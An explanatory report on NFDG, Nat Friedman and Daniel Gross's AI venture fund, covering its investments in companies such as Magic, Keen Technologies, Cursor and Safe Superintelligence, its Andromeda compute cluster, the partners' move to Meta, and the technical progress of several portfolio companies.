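# NFDG's AI startup investments: Perplexity, Magic, Keen Technologies and others

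## What is NFDG, and which AI companies did it back?

NFDG is a venture capital partnership that Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross founded to invest in artificial intelligence companies, and it is named after their initials. Friedman ran GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, from 2018 to 2021. During that time GitHub built Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot reached its first users in 2021, well before ChatGPT. Gross sold a search startup to Apple in 2013 and led AI work there. In 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI lab that NFDG then invested in.

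The first version of Copilot helped programmers type code, while a coding agent carries out a software task over many steps, editing files and running tests as it goes. The partners backed some of the companies below to automate programming when most AI coding tools still offered only Copilot-style suggestions.

### From research grants to a billion-dollar fund

The two men's best-known joint project before the fund was AI Grant. According to its website, it began in 2017 with small research grants to 36 people, some of whom later founded companies such as Cohere. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, the partners relaunched it to invest in products. They argued that research had become abundant while work on products was only starting. In their call for applications, which fundsforNGOs reposted, they wrote that making a product people love is arguably more creative than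 "raising money and spending it to scale up a training cluster".

They published a list of product ideas with the call. One was a tool that would answer a question with a custom article and citations, much like Perplexity, a company in AI Grant's first batch. Others were copilots for legal work, sales and customer support. In the list, they also noted that customers spent $3 billion a year on the freelance marketplace Upwork and asked how many of those jobs large models could do.

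Each startup received $250,000 through a SAFE, a contract under which the investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells some at a fixed price. The SAFE had no valuation cap or discount, so nobody had to agree on what the company was worth, and AI Grant would get its shares at the same price as the later investors. AI Grant could also claim any better terms that the company offered to another SAFE holder. Microsoft, which joined the programme in 2022, added $250,000 in cloud credits for each startup. Since every company received the same sum, from Perplexity to a maker of AI-generated textures, a place in AI Grant is weak evidence of how strongly the investors believed in a company.

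The partners put $10 million into AI Grant. Separately, they invested $1 million to $100 million at a time in larger rounds, usually as lead investors. SaaStr's *The Unlikely Journey of One Of Silicon Valley’s Fastest-Growing Debut Venture Funds* puts the NFDG fund at $1.1 billion. AI Grant's budget was less than 1% of that amount.

The two men could thus invest in a company through AI Grant, through NFDG or with their own money, and announcements often name only the men, which makes it hard to tell which investments were the fund's. For example, Microsoft's 2022 announcement described Gross as an early investor in the payments company Stripe, long before NFDG existed. *Meta in talks to buy out AI venture fund* (Investing.com, 2025) listed Stripe among NFDG's holdings. These accounts can both be true, but only the Investing.com article is evidence about the fund.

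### Compute as part of the deal

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of calculation, or compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Most of it runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

The first and usually largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text or code one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been further trained to follow instructions or solve tasks. Developers often then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Scaling means improving models by using more compute, data and parameters (the model's adjustable numbers).

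AI startups had trouble finding GPUs in 2023, so Friedman and Gross secured their own supply. That June they announced the Andromeda Cluster, 2,512 Nvidia H100 chips for startups in their portfolio. NFDG committed more than $100 million upfront and had over 4,000 GPUs by early 2024, according to Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs*.

A young company's alternatives were to sign a contract of several years with Amazon or Google, or to queue at a smaller cloud provider and risk losing its place to a bigger customer. Neither suited a company that needed many chips for a short time. For example, a two-week training run on 1,000 GPUs takes 336,000 GPU-hours, while a one-year contract for the same chips covers 8.76 million, about 26 times as many.

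Andromeda took on the long commitment instead. It leased capacity from CoreWeave and other providers, then rented each startup the amount it needed at a small margin. Startups therefore paid for their compute, but NFDG's investment gave them access to it at a time when cash alone did not guarantee any. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Pika, which generates video, both used the cluster. It gave the partners a way to win deals against richer venture firms. It also exposed them to a loss if demand for GPUs fell, so the cluster was a more direct bet on near-term demand for compute than a stake in any one startup.

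Andromeda soon sold out of its own capacity, and it became a broker as its staff began calling telecom companies and cryptocurrency miners to find more. *Andromeda* (Nanos, Nishball and Patel) compares the company to a part-time procurement team for startups. It has since become a separate company, with NFDG among its backers, and no longer gives NFDG's companies preferential treatment. Its annualised revenue passed $100 million in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that the investment firm Paradigm had invested $60 million in total, and Upstarts Media puts Andromeda's valuation at $1.5 billion.

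### The main holdings

The table gives one funding round for each company. The amounts are totals for the round, since companies seldom disclose what each investor paid. In the table, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and a context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

| Company | What it makes | Round | Who invested | Later development |
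|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Search engine that answers with citations | April 2024, $63 million | Gross led; AI Grant invested earlier | Reported valuation of $20 billion in September 2025 |
| Magic | Coding models with very long context windows | February 2024, $117 million | NFDG led | Raised $320 million more in August 2024 |
| Keen Technologies | AGI research under the game programmer John Carmack | August 2022, $20 million | Both partners led | Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, joined in 2023 |
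| Pika | Video generator | 2023, $55 million over several rounds | Both partners led the early rounds | Raised $80 million more in June 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Research towards a safe AI more capable than people | September 2024, $1 billion | NFDG, with larger firms | Valuation of $32 billion in April 2025; Gross left that June |
| Cursor | AI code editor | First AI Grant batch, $250,000 | AI Grant | Agreed to a sale in 2026 |
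| Character.AI | Chatbots that play characters | March 2023, $150 million | Friedman took part; NFDG later held a stake | Announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 |
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | June 2023, $19 million | Both partners, as co-leads | Raised $500 million in February 2026 |
| Suno | Songs from text prompts | May 2024, $125 million | Both partners took part | Raised $250 million in November 2025 |
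| EvolutionaryScale | Models for designing proteins | June 2024, $142 million | Both partners, as co-leads | Its team joined the research institute Biohub in November 2025 |
| MatX | Chips for language models | 2024, $25 million | Both partners | Raised $500 million in February 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Insurance and safety standards for AI agents | July 2025, $15 million | NFDG led | Publishes a standard for companies that deploy agents |

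Where the table lists "both partners", the public announcements name the two men but don't specify whether they invested through NFDG or with their own money. Gross co-founded Safe Superintelligence and was its chief executive for a time, so NFDG's stake in the company can hardly count as an outsider's judgement.

### The move to Meta

In June 2025, Huang and Weinberg reported in The Information (*Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross*) that Meta wanted Friedman and Gross to help lead its AI work and was discussing buying part of their fund. Investing.com's summary of the report put the price at over $1 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta’s new AI lab* (2025), Meta had first tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and turned to hiring Gross after his co-founder Ilya Sutskever rejected the offer. Friedman and Gross had both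 joined Meta by early July.

Siegler, quoting The Information, described an unusual plan in which Meta would buy a substantial portion of NFDG's holdings and pay out the fund's limited partners, the outside investors whose money it managed. Meta would end up with minority stakes in the startups. SaaStr dates the news of a formal offer to 5 July and puts the fund's paper gain at four times its money in two years. There is little evidence that the purchase went through. That October, Fortune's *Goldman's acquisition of Industry Ventures is a bet on soaring secondaries* (2025) mentioned "Meta's half-acquisition" of NFDG in passing as something that had happened. This suggests the deal was completed, but the article doesn't give the price or the share that Meta took.

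Gross now works on compute at a far larger scale than Andromeda's. In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg put him and Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, in charge of Meta Compute, a programme to build tens of gigawatts of capacity this decade, according to Axios's *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg announces new 'Meta Compute' initiative* describes Gross's role as long-term capacity strategy, supplier partnerships and planning. In November 2026, Meta's *Media Gallery* still listed him as co-lead of Meta Compute.

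Friedman went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, where he is head of product. He is not on Meta's public list of executives, but the list covers only a small part of the company's management, so his absence is weak evidence about his role.

NFDG still exists, but Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman no longer run it. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, recorded at the company's conference in spring 2026, Gross said, "We used to run a venture firm". Upstarts Media reports that the two partners stepped back but the firm carried on, and that Hersh Desai, who had worked on Andromeda in its early days, "now leads investment activities for NFDG". Investor databases also list NFDG in funding rounds after the partners moved to Meta.

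That does not confirm any particular database entry. Companies often announce a round months after the investors commit, so a deal dated late 2025 may be one that Friedman or Gross made before leaving. A new investment made since the summer of 2025 probably reflects Desai's judgement more than theirs.

### Why an investment is not a forecast

The investments in the table are not necessarily predictions of success, because a venture investment can be worth making even when the company will probably fail. Suppose a stake would return 50 times its cost if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investor breaks even, on average, if the chance of success is 2%. At 5%, the expected return is 2.5 times the cost, so the investor should still buy, provided there is enough money to make many such bets.

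An investor can therefore back companies whose theories contradict each other. One company might succeed only if scaling leads to AGI, and another only if scaling stalls and a different method takes over. Suppose the investor puts $1 million into each and gives each a 5% chance. Because they cannot both succeed, there is a 10% chance that one does and a 90% chance that the investor loses the whole $2 million. The expected return is still $5 million. AI Grant publicly took a milder version of this view, telling applicants that it might well fund rival products because the market was big enough for both, as it had been for Uber and Lyft.

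Refusals are also hard to interpret. An investor might think a company has a 60% chance of success and still turn it down because the price is so high that success would return only 1.5 times the cost. The expected return would then be 0.9 times the cost, a loss.

A profit-seeking investor's stake suggests that they thought the chance of success was better than one divided by the multiple they hoped to earn. This minimum chance rises with the price, because large multiples are harder to reach from a high valuation. A company that sells shares at a valuation of $5 billion must reach $250 billion to return 50 times the money, and more if later share sales dilute the stake. An investor who hopes for only five times the money needs a 20% chance of success to break even. A large cheque at a high valuation is therefore better evidence of belief than a small early one, although outsiders rarely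 learn what multiple the investor had in mind.

Even then, the investor may believe only that someone will later pay more for the shares, which can happen whether or not the company's theory proves correct. Under the plan Siegler described, NFDG's limited partners would receive cash from Meta in 2025 even if none of the fund's companies had produced AGI. So a stake in an AGI company is very weak evidence of when the investor expects AGI to arrive.

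The list is also skewed. Clera's *AI Grant*, an entry in an investor database, shows 15 companies for the whole programme, while AI Grant's own website names 26 in the first batch alone. At $250,000 each, those 26 cost $6.5 million. They included Perplexity and Cursor, which people remember, along with an appointment scheduler, an email composer and a service that supplied AI friends for the chat platform Discord. A table of well-known holdings leaves out most of the small bets that came to little, so it makes the partners look more accurate and more single-minded than they were.

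## What did the bets on automated programming produce?

In February 2024 Friedman and Gross invested $100 million, about 9% of NFDG's $1.1 billion fund, in Magic, a startup trying to build an AI software engineer. By September 2026 Magic had reported very efficient pretraining but had not released the resulting model. Meanwhile, Cursor, in which the partners had invested far less, had become a popular coding tool, and SpaceX had bought it for $60 billion.

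### A colleague instead of a copilot

Gross explained the investment in Magic by comparing the revenue from a copilot with the value of an AI colleague. If a copilot subscription costs $240 a year and a programmer costs $150,000, an AI that did a tenth of the programmer's work would be worth $15,000 a year to the employer, more than 60 times the price of the subscription. A market that large could make Magic worth backing even if it would probably fail.

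Eric Steinberger, Magic's co-founder and chief executive, was pursuing AGI as well as the market for programmers. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, he called an AI software engineer the "minimum viable AGI". He reasoned that Magic's staff build AI by writing software, so an AI that could do all their jobs could build its own successor. Magic could then run many copies of it, and some could work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The argument is weakest in its step from writing software to doing research, because researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and wait for the results. A system could therefore write excellent code and still speed up AI research only modestly.

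Steinberger also thought Magic had to train its own models. He argued that if a startup built a $100 billion business on another lab's model, the lab could double its price for the next version, launch a competing product and undercut the startup. He expected the value to end up with AGI developers and hardware makers, "never at the application level".

Magic had far less money than OpenAI or Google. Steinberger argued that a company needs enough money to build AGI, but that having much more would not get it there substantially sooner. He accepted that this was a bet, since Magic would not have $100 billion if AGI turned out to cost that much.

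### The 100-million-token model

Magic began by trying to expand the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. A model that can read only a few files at a time may miss how the rest of a program works, so Magic wanted its model to read all of a customer's code, documentation and software libraries together. In August 2024, Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* introduced LTM-2-mini (LTM stands for long-term memory), with a window of 100 million tokens, or about 10 million lines of code.

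Ordinary language models struggle at that length because of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer computes a third list, a query, and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. It then averages their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The old keys and values don't change, so the computer stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token.

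Magic calculated how large it would be for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. Llama has 126 layers. Each has 8 key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values, and each head uses 128 numbers of 2 bytes each. The last 2 in the sum is there because the model stores both a key and a value:

126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.5 MB a token

For 100 million tokens, the cache would take 51.6 TB. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so one user would need 646 of them just to hold the cache. Magic's figure is 638 because it rounded the total down to 51 TB before dividing. At Llama's real limit of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes about 66 GB and fits on one chip.

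Magic said its design needed only a small fraction of one H100's memory per user for a context of 100 million tokens, and that handling the context took roughly a thousandth of the computation that Llama's attention required. Magic did not describe how the design works.

A model that stores so much less might simply lose information, so Magic needed a test that would expose this. The popular test at the time, Needle In A Haystack, hides a fact in a long text and asks the model to find it. But a sentence about two people having coffee stands out in a novel about whales, and a model can do well by remembering only what looks odd. Magic's alternative, HashHop, uses random strings, which contain no such clues and cannot be compressed. The model reads a shuffled list of pairs, such as:

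- mB2 → kR9
- aX4 → qT7
- qT7 → mB2

Starting from aX4, the model should answer qT7, mB2, kR9. That takes three hops through the list, much as a programmer might trace a variable through several files. In a harder version, the model must answer kR9 directly, without writing down the steps.

Magic trained a model with the LTM architecture on such strings and tested it on chains of one to six hops. When the model wrote out the steps, it scored 100% at up to 32 million tokens, 95% at 50 million, and between 85% and 95% at 100 million. When it had to make two hops at once, it scored 80% at 100 million. Recall got worse with three or more hops at once.

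These results show good memory, but a model can find every definition in a codebase and still write bad code. Magic offered much less evidence of programming ability. Its prototype, several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, built a calculator with an unfamiliar interface framework and added a password-strength meter to Documenso, an open-source project. Magic conceded that the prototype's coding was not good enough yet.

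An archived copy of the same post puts Magic's total funding at $515 million, including $320 million from a new round that Friedman and Gross joined. News reports at the time gave $465 million, the sum of the rounds Magic had announced: $28 million by early 2023, $117 million in February 2024 and the new $320 million. Magic may have raised the other $50 million without a separate announcement, so the company's own figure is the better one for the total.

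### Cheaper pretraining

In August 2024 Magic had 23 employees and 8,000 H100s, and was training a larger LTM-2 model. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) explained part of the company's long silence after that. In late 2024 the company had trained a small model designed for very long contexts, but its first attempts to scale up pretraining "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". The team then fixed bugs and found settings that kept training stable as models grew.

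Magic then looked for ways to get more from each unit of compute. Many changes that help tiny models do nothing for large ones, so Magic tested each change on three models whose training compute spanned a factor of 100. It kept only the changes that, judging by the trend, would still help at full scale. By Magic's measure, its early 2026 recipe was only 1.9 times as efficient as the one from late 2024. The July version was 11 times as efficient as the early 2026 recipe, and the September version was 24 times as efficient as July's.

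Magic measured the results in bits per byte, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, that token adds 1 bit to the total, and if it gave 1/4, the token adds 2. The score is this total divided by the length of the text in bytes, and lower is better. Dividing by the number of tokens would make comparisons unfair, because models split text into tokens of different lengths.

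The table compares two of Magic's September 2026 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). All scores are for base models. The last two columns show how many times less compute Magic's recipe needs to match DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magic, 1.58 × 10²³ FLOPs | Magic, 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | Saving against DeepSeek | Saving against Nemotron |
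|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 times | 47 times |
| Recent research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 times | 35 times |
| Worked maths solutions | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 times | 15 times |

The gap between 0.202 and 0.194 adds up to 8 bits over a 1,000-byte file, so the larger Magic model assigns the whole file 2⁸, or 256, times the probability.

Magic estimated training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 48.9 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, this gives 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 61 times the compute of Magic's smaller run, which had the same score on code. Magic got a multiplier of 48 because it fitted a curve through all its runs, and the curve reaches DeepSeek's score at about 2.0 × 10²³ FLOPs.

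The multipliers vary so much partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. On private code, a smaller DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, scored 0.206, only 2% worse than V4 Pro. By Magic's curve, matching V4 Pro takes more than twice as much compute as matching V4 Flash, so a slightly worse score for a rival produces a much larger multiplier. The multiplier of 127 for maths is due in large part to DeepSeek's weakness on that text. Nemotron did much better, and the multiplier against it was only 15.

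Training data matters too. Magic focuses on software and AI research and gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. Its saving over DeepSeek was 120-fold on computer science papers but 21-fold on maths papers.

Magic chose the test texts to keep its models from scoring well by memory. The code came from Magic's own codebase and from private ones it had acquired from other startups, and the papers were recent and had few citations. For the maths test, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, wrote solutions to private problems, and Magic kept the solutions with correct answers. Magic also removed test documents that closely resembled its training data. It could not check for overlap with its rivals' training data, but any such overlap would have helped the rivals. The maths test may also favour models trained on solutions like Kimi's.

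Magic put the cost of the smaller run at about $0.5 million and the larger at about $4 million, not including the cost of finding the recipe. The three earlier full-scale models that Magic lists used a total of 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, four times as many as the larger run.

The comparison also leaves out the strongest closed models, whose base versions outsiders cannot access. Magic cites evidence that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, an older open model. Magic's advantage over Kimi K2 on private code was 31-fold, so its lead over Muse Spark may be closer to ninefold.

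### What prediction scores leave out

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, while a coding agent has to recover from its own mistakes, sometimes over hours. In Magic's own data, Nemotron's base model predicted the maths solutions better than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Yet after reinforcement learning, Nemotron solved 27% of a set of competition maths problems and DeepSeek solved 65%. Magic suspects that Nvidia's later training was weaker.

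Magic ran a short round of reinforcement learning on its own models, then tested them on the same 400 private problems. The larger model solved 72%, just behind Kimi K3 at 75%, and the smaller one solved 31%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 100% and Anthropic's Claude 5.1 solved 98%. If, as Magic presumes, its rivals used orders of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning, 72% is a strong result for a $4 million base model. But the problems test maths, and Magic published no test of the new model as a coding agent and no new long-context results.

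In the Sequoia interview, Steinberger had said that reliability on long tasks was probably the last big problem on the way to AGI. In September 2026, Magic's next step was to scale up reinforcement learning for such tasks. The company wrote that it looked forward to "releasing the thing" but gave no date. The partners invested $100 million, and Magic has so far produced a promising way to train base models but not the AI colleague.

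### The AGI Readiness Policy

Magic adopted a safety policy long before it had a product. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the policy at length. Under the policy, if a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. If the tests were not ready by then, Magic would halt development until they were.

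The tests were to cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, and models that copy themselves and fund their own operation, and they might also cover help with biological weapons. One warning sign would be a model that made it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new software vulnerabilities. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its output, with a pause in development as the last resort.

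METR notes that Magic and xAI rely on benchmarks more heavily than most other developers. A numerical trigger is easy to check, but a programming score is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. METR also leaves Magic off its list of seven companies that commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without that step, a company can underestimate what its model can do.

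In September 2026 Magic promised an updated policy covering conditions for release, safety requirements during reinforcement learning and its approach to alignment research. Magic gave no LiveCodeBench score for its new model, so outsiders can't tell whether it has met the old policy's trigger.

### Cursor took the other route

Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, started with the product. According to Contrary Research, its founders expected AI to keep improving through scaling even without breakthroughs, and they wanted an editor with AI built in throughout. They adapted Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's open-source code editor, and launched Cursor in March 2023. It relied on OpenAI's models, a dependence Steinberger wanted Magic to avoid.

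Friedman is the only one of the two partners named among the investors in Cursor's $8 million seed round, which OpenAI's Startup Fund led. StartupIntros (2023) dates the round to 11 October 2023 and lists him as an angel, meaning he invested his own money. Gross's known link to Cursor is an earlier $250,000 from AI Grant.

By 2026 Cursor had $4 billion in annualised revenue and its tools were generating 150 million lines of code a day for businesses, according to Fortune (2026). Lines of code are a crude measure, since a long program can be worse than a short one, but the revenue supports half of Gross's argument, that companies will pay a great deal for AI that programs. Magic had no product on sale, and the money went to Cursor and the big labs.

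In April 2026, SpaceX, which by then included Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced that it had the right to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it (WTOP, *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026). In June it chose to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about twice the startup's valuation the previous November. SpaceX paid entirely in shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before closing. The deal took effect on 14 August (Advisor Perspectives, *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*, 2026).

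Cursor's shareholders received about 389 million SpaceX shares, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026), which implies a price of roughly $154 a share. They would have received only about 312 million at June's share price, but the price then fell by about a fifth. The size of Friedman's stake is not public, but every 0.1% of Cursor was worth $60 million at the sale price, or 240 times AI Grant's investment.

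The sale is hard to reconcile with Steinberger's view that applications would capture none of the value. But his warning that a supplier would squeeze its customers to promote its own product soon looked more accurate. Two weeks after the deal closed, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November, and would not provide future ones. OpenAI gave a different reason from the one Steinberger had predicted, saying that Musk's companies had broken earlier contracts and that it did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms. SpaceX still had its own models and chips, and Cursor's investors had already been able to exchange their stakes for SpaceX shares.

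## Did the partners bet on scaling, or on another route to AGI?

Friedman and Gross bet on both. In 2022 they led a funding round for Keen Technologies, whose founder wanted to reach AGI without large language models. In 2024 Gross co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Ilya Sutskever, who had helped make scaling the industry's main method. Friedman and Gross also invested that year in MatX, which designs chips for language models.

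### Carmack's small team

John Carmack, who programmed the game Doom and later worked on virtual reality at Oculus and Meta, raised $20 million for Keen in August 2022. The other backers included Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify, the chip designer Jim Keller and Sequoia Capital. Carmack could have put up the whole sum himself. He said in a tweet, quoted in Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M*, that other people's money gave him "a greater sense of discipline and determination", and that he was glad Friedman had pushed him to take it. Friedman evidently wanted this deal, but the entire round was only a fifth of what the partners later put into Magic.

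Carmack thought the big labs had plenty of resources but weren't independent enough. In Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence*, he said the field was "awash in capital, compute, and data" but still dominated by fashions. He also expected AGI to need fewer lines of code than people had assumed. If so, a handful of people could write it, and a large budget would be less of an advantage.

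Keen's timelines came from its founders rather than its investors. In 2022 Carmack said AGI was probably less than ten years from the market. In September 2023 he partnered with Richard Sutton, and Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) called the partnership Keen's first public milestone. They aimed to build a prototype by 2030 that would show "AGI signs of life", a much lower bar than AGI.

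Sutton is an unlikely opponent of scaling. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of large language models often cite, argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said language models confirm the lesson because they improved enormously with more compute, but violate it because they depend on text that people wrote, which is finite. He wants a system that can use more compute to learn from its own experience.

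### Learning without forgetting

A language model's parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed once people start using it, so a conversation gives the model new text to read but doesn't change them. In *Research Directions*, Keen Technologies' slides for a May 2025 talk, Carmack wrote that such models "can know everything without learning anything".

Changing the weights during use is hard because of catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network learns Pong and then Ms. Pac-Man. It uses the same weights for both games, so the changes that improve its play at Ms. Pac-Man can ruin its play at Pong. Ordinary training avoids this by shuffling the examples, so the network keeps practicing both games. But a robot or an animal gets its experience in order and may not repeat a task for months.

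Carmack also wanted old skills to help with new games, so that an experienced player wouldn't start a new one as a complete beginner. But he noted that Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many tasks, did worse on a new game when it built on that training than a model that learned the game from scratch.

He sketched a test for both problems. An agent would play eight Atari games in turn, for 400,000 frames each, and go through the set three times. The total is 9.6 million frames, or about 44 hours of play at 60 frames a second. Only the last round would count, so an agent that had forgotten the first game by the time it came up again would score lower. Nobody would tell the agent which game it was playing or swap in a separate set of weights.

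Ideally, the agent would face all this in real time. Most research simulators pause until the agent chooses a move, and researchers often run many copies at once to collect experience faster. A physical robot has only one stream of experience, and its surroundings keep changing while it chooses a move.

### A robot that plays Atari

Keen built a robot to study the real-time part of the problem. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that costs under $1,000 to build. A small computer runs the game on a five-inch screen. A camera films the screen, a desktop computer chooses among 18 joystick actions, and three motors move an ordinary Atari controller. Square codes beside the picture signal when the agent has scored. Carmack had found that the trickiest part, surprisingly, was reading the score and the number of lives from the game picture.

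The delay from a signal on the screen to the joystick's response is about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's reaction time. The agent sees 30 frames a second, so the game advances about five frames before an action takes effect, not counting the time the neural network needs to choose it. Carmack reported in 2025 that the best agents from simulation did poorly with such delays.

The agent estimates how much reward will follow each action and usually picks the best, with an occasional random choice to explore. It then corrects its estimate using the rewards that actually arrive over the next 12 frames:

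target = r₁ + 0.99r₂ + … + 0.99¹¹r₁₂ + 0.99¹²V

Here r₁ to r₁₂ are the rewards in those frames, and V is the agent's estimate of all later rewards. The factor of 0.99 makes distant rewards count for less, which suits quick reactions better than long plans. A point scored 100 frames later, or just over three seconds, has 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

For each update, the agent uses its four most recent moments and 12 drawn at random from its stored experience. The random draws are a form of the shuffling that Carmack wanted to get away from, though limited to the agent's own experience.

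Javed and his co-authors ran the agent on six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours at a time. They repeated each game at least four times, for about 145 hours in total. The agent learned every game, and nobody had to fix the robot.

They then moved trained agents to a second robot of the same design and stopped them from learning. Scores fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle went the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Performance improved in two of the games when the researchers let the agents keep learning on the new robot.

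This is good evidence for part of Keen's argument. A tiny physical difference spoiled a fixed skill, and further learning helped repair it. But each agent learned only one game, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could learn Ms. Pac-Man and still remember Pong. The learning method also largely combined existing techniques. Keen had built a cheap and reliable setup for studying continual learning, but had not solved the hardest part of the problem.

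### Sutton leaves Keen

The paper came out in June 2026. On 13 July, Sutton announced that he and Khurram Javed, its lead author, had left Keen to found Oak Lab, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sutton praised Carmack and described Oak's approach as "a slightly different path". Keen, which had listed six researchers in 2025, lost two of them, including the most famous.

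Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", and his proposed cure has two parts. Training changes each weight w by a small amount:

new w = old w − α × g

The gradient g measures how changing the weight would affect the error, and the step size α controls how far the weight moves. Sutton wants the system to learn a separate α for every weight. If g is 2, a weight with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.2, while one with a step size of 0.0001 moves by only 0.0002. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, which would protect old knowledge, and a few would have larger step sizes so the network could keep learning. The second part regularly adds new units with random weights, because a network loses its initial variety when it trains for a long time.

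Sutton and Javed hope to make the combination work over the next couple of years, so "curable" is a prediction. Javed thinks a language model could learn this way too, but developers would have to train it from scratch with the new methods. Oak's eventual target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admits this is impossible with today's memory chips and estimates it is five to ten years away.

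Cursor, another of the partners' investments, had already put a cruder form of continual learning into use. Javed pointed out that it updates the weights of its code-completion model using data from its users. But Cursor pools many people's data into one large update, while Javed wants each person to be able to teach their own copy.

### Language models learn new games

Keen's approach looked better in early 2026, when language models did very poorly at unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced small interactive worlds with no instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. People could solve all the worlds, but the leading models scored under 1%.

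By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The adapted set-up preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The difference of about 30 percentage points shows how much the model relies on its earlier reasoning. With access to it, the model can learn a new game without any change to its weights, which is hard to reconcile with Carmack's remark that language models know things without learning.

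But ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what Keen is working on. Its games wait for the player to move, so a model can take as long as it needs to choose. The benchmark also doesn't require a model to keep a skill in its weights after its notes are gone, or to cope with a worn joystick and delayed camera images. A company could now build a very capable game-playing agent from a language model, but Keen's question about lifelong learning is still unanswered.

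### Safe Superintelligence

SSI launched in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and planned to sell nothing until it had done so. The founders wanted to protect the research from product deadlines and commercial pressure. The drawback is that outsiders have no product to judge the company's progress by.

SSI is better evidence of Gross's beliefs than Keen is, because he committed his working life to it as well as NFDG's money. But even at the start, SSI was not simply a bet on scaling. When it raised $1 billion in September 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that people talked about scaling without asking what they were scaling, and that he would approach scaling differently from OpenAI.

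He developed the point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. Scaling had appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But pretraining data is finite, and he doubted that 100 times more scale alone would transform AI. He thought the deeper problem was that models generalise much worse than people. He expected an AI that could learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

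Magic's compute savings support the idea that better research can replace large amounts of it. But Magic's larger model beat its smaller one, so scale still seems to help.

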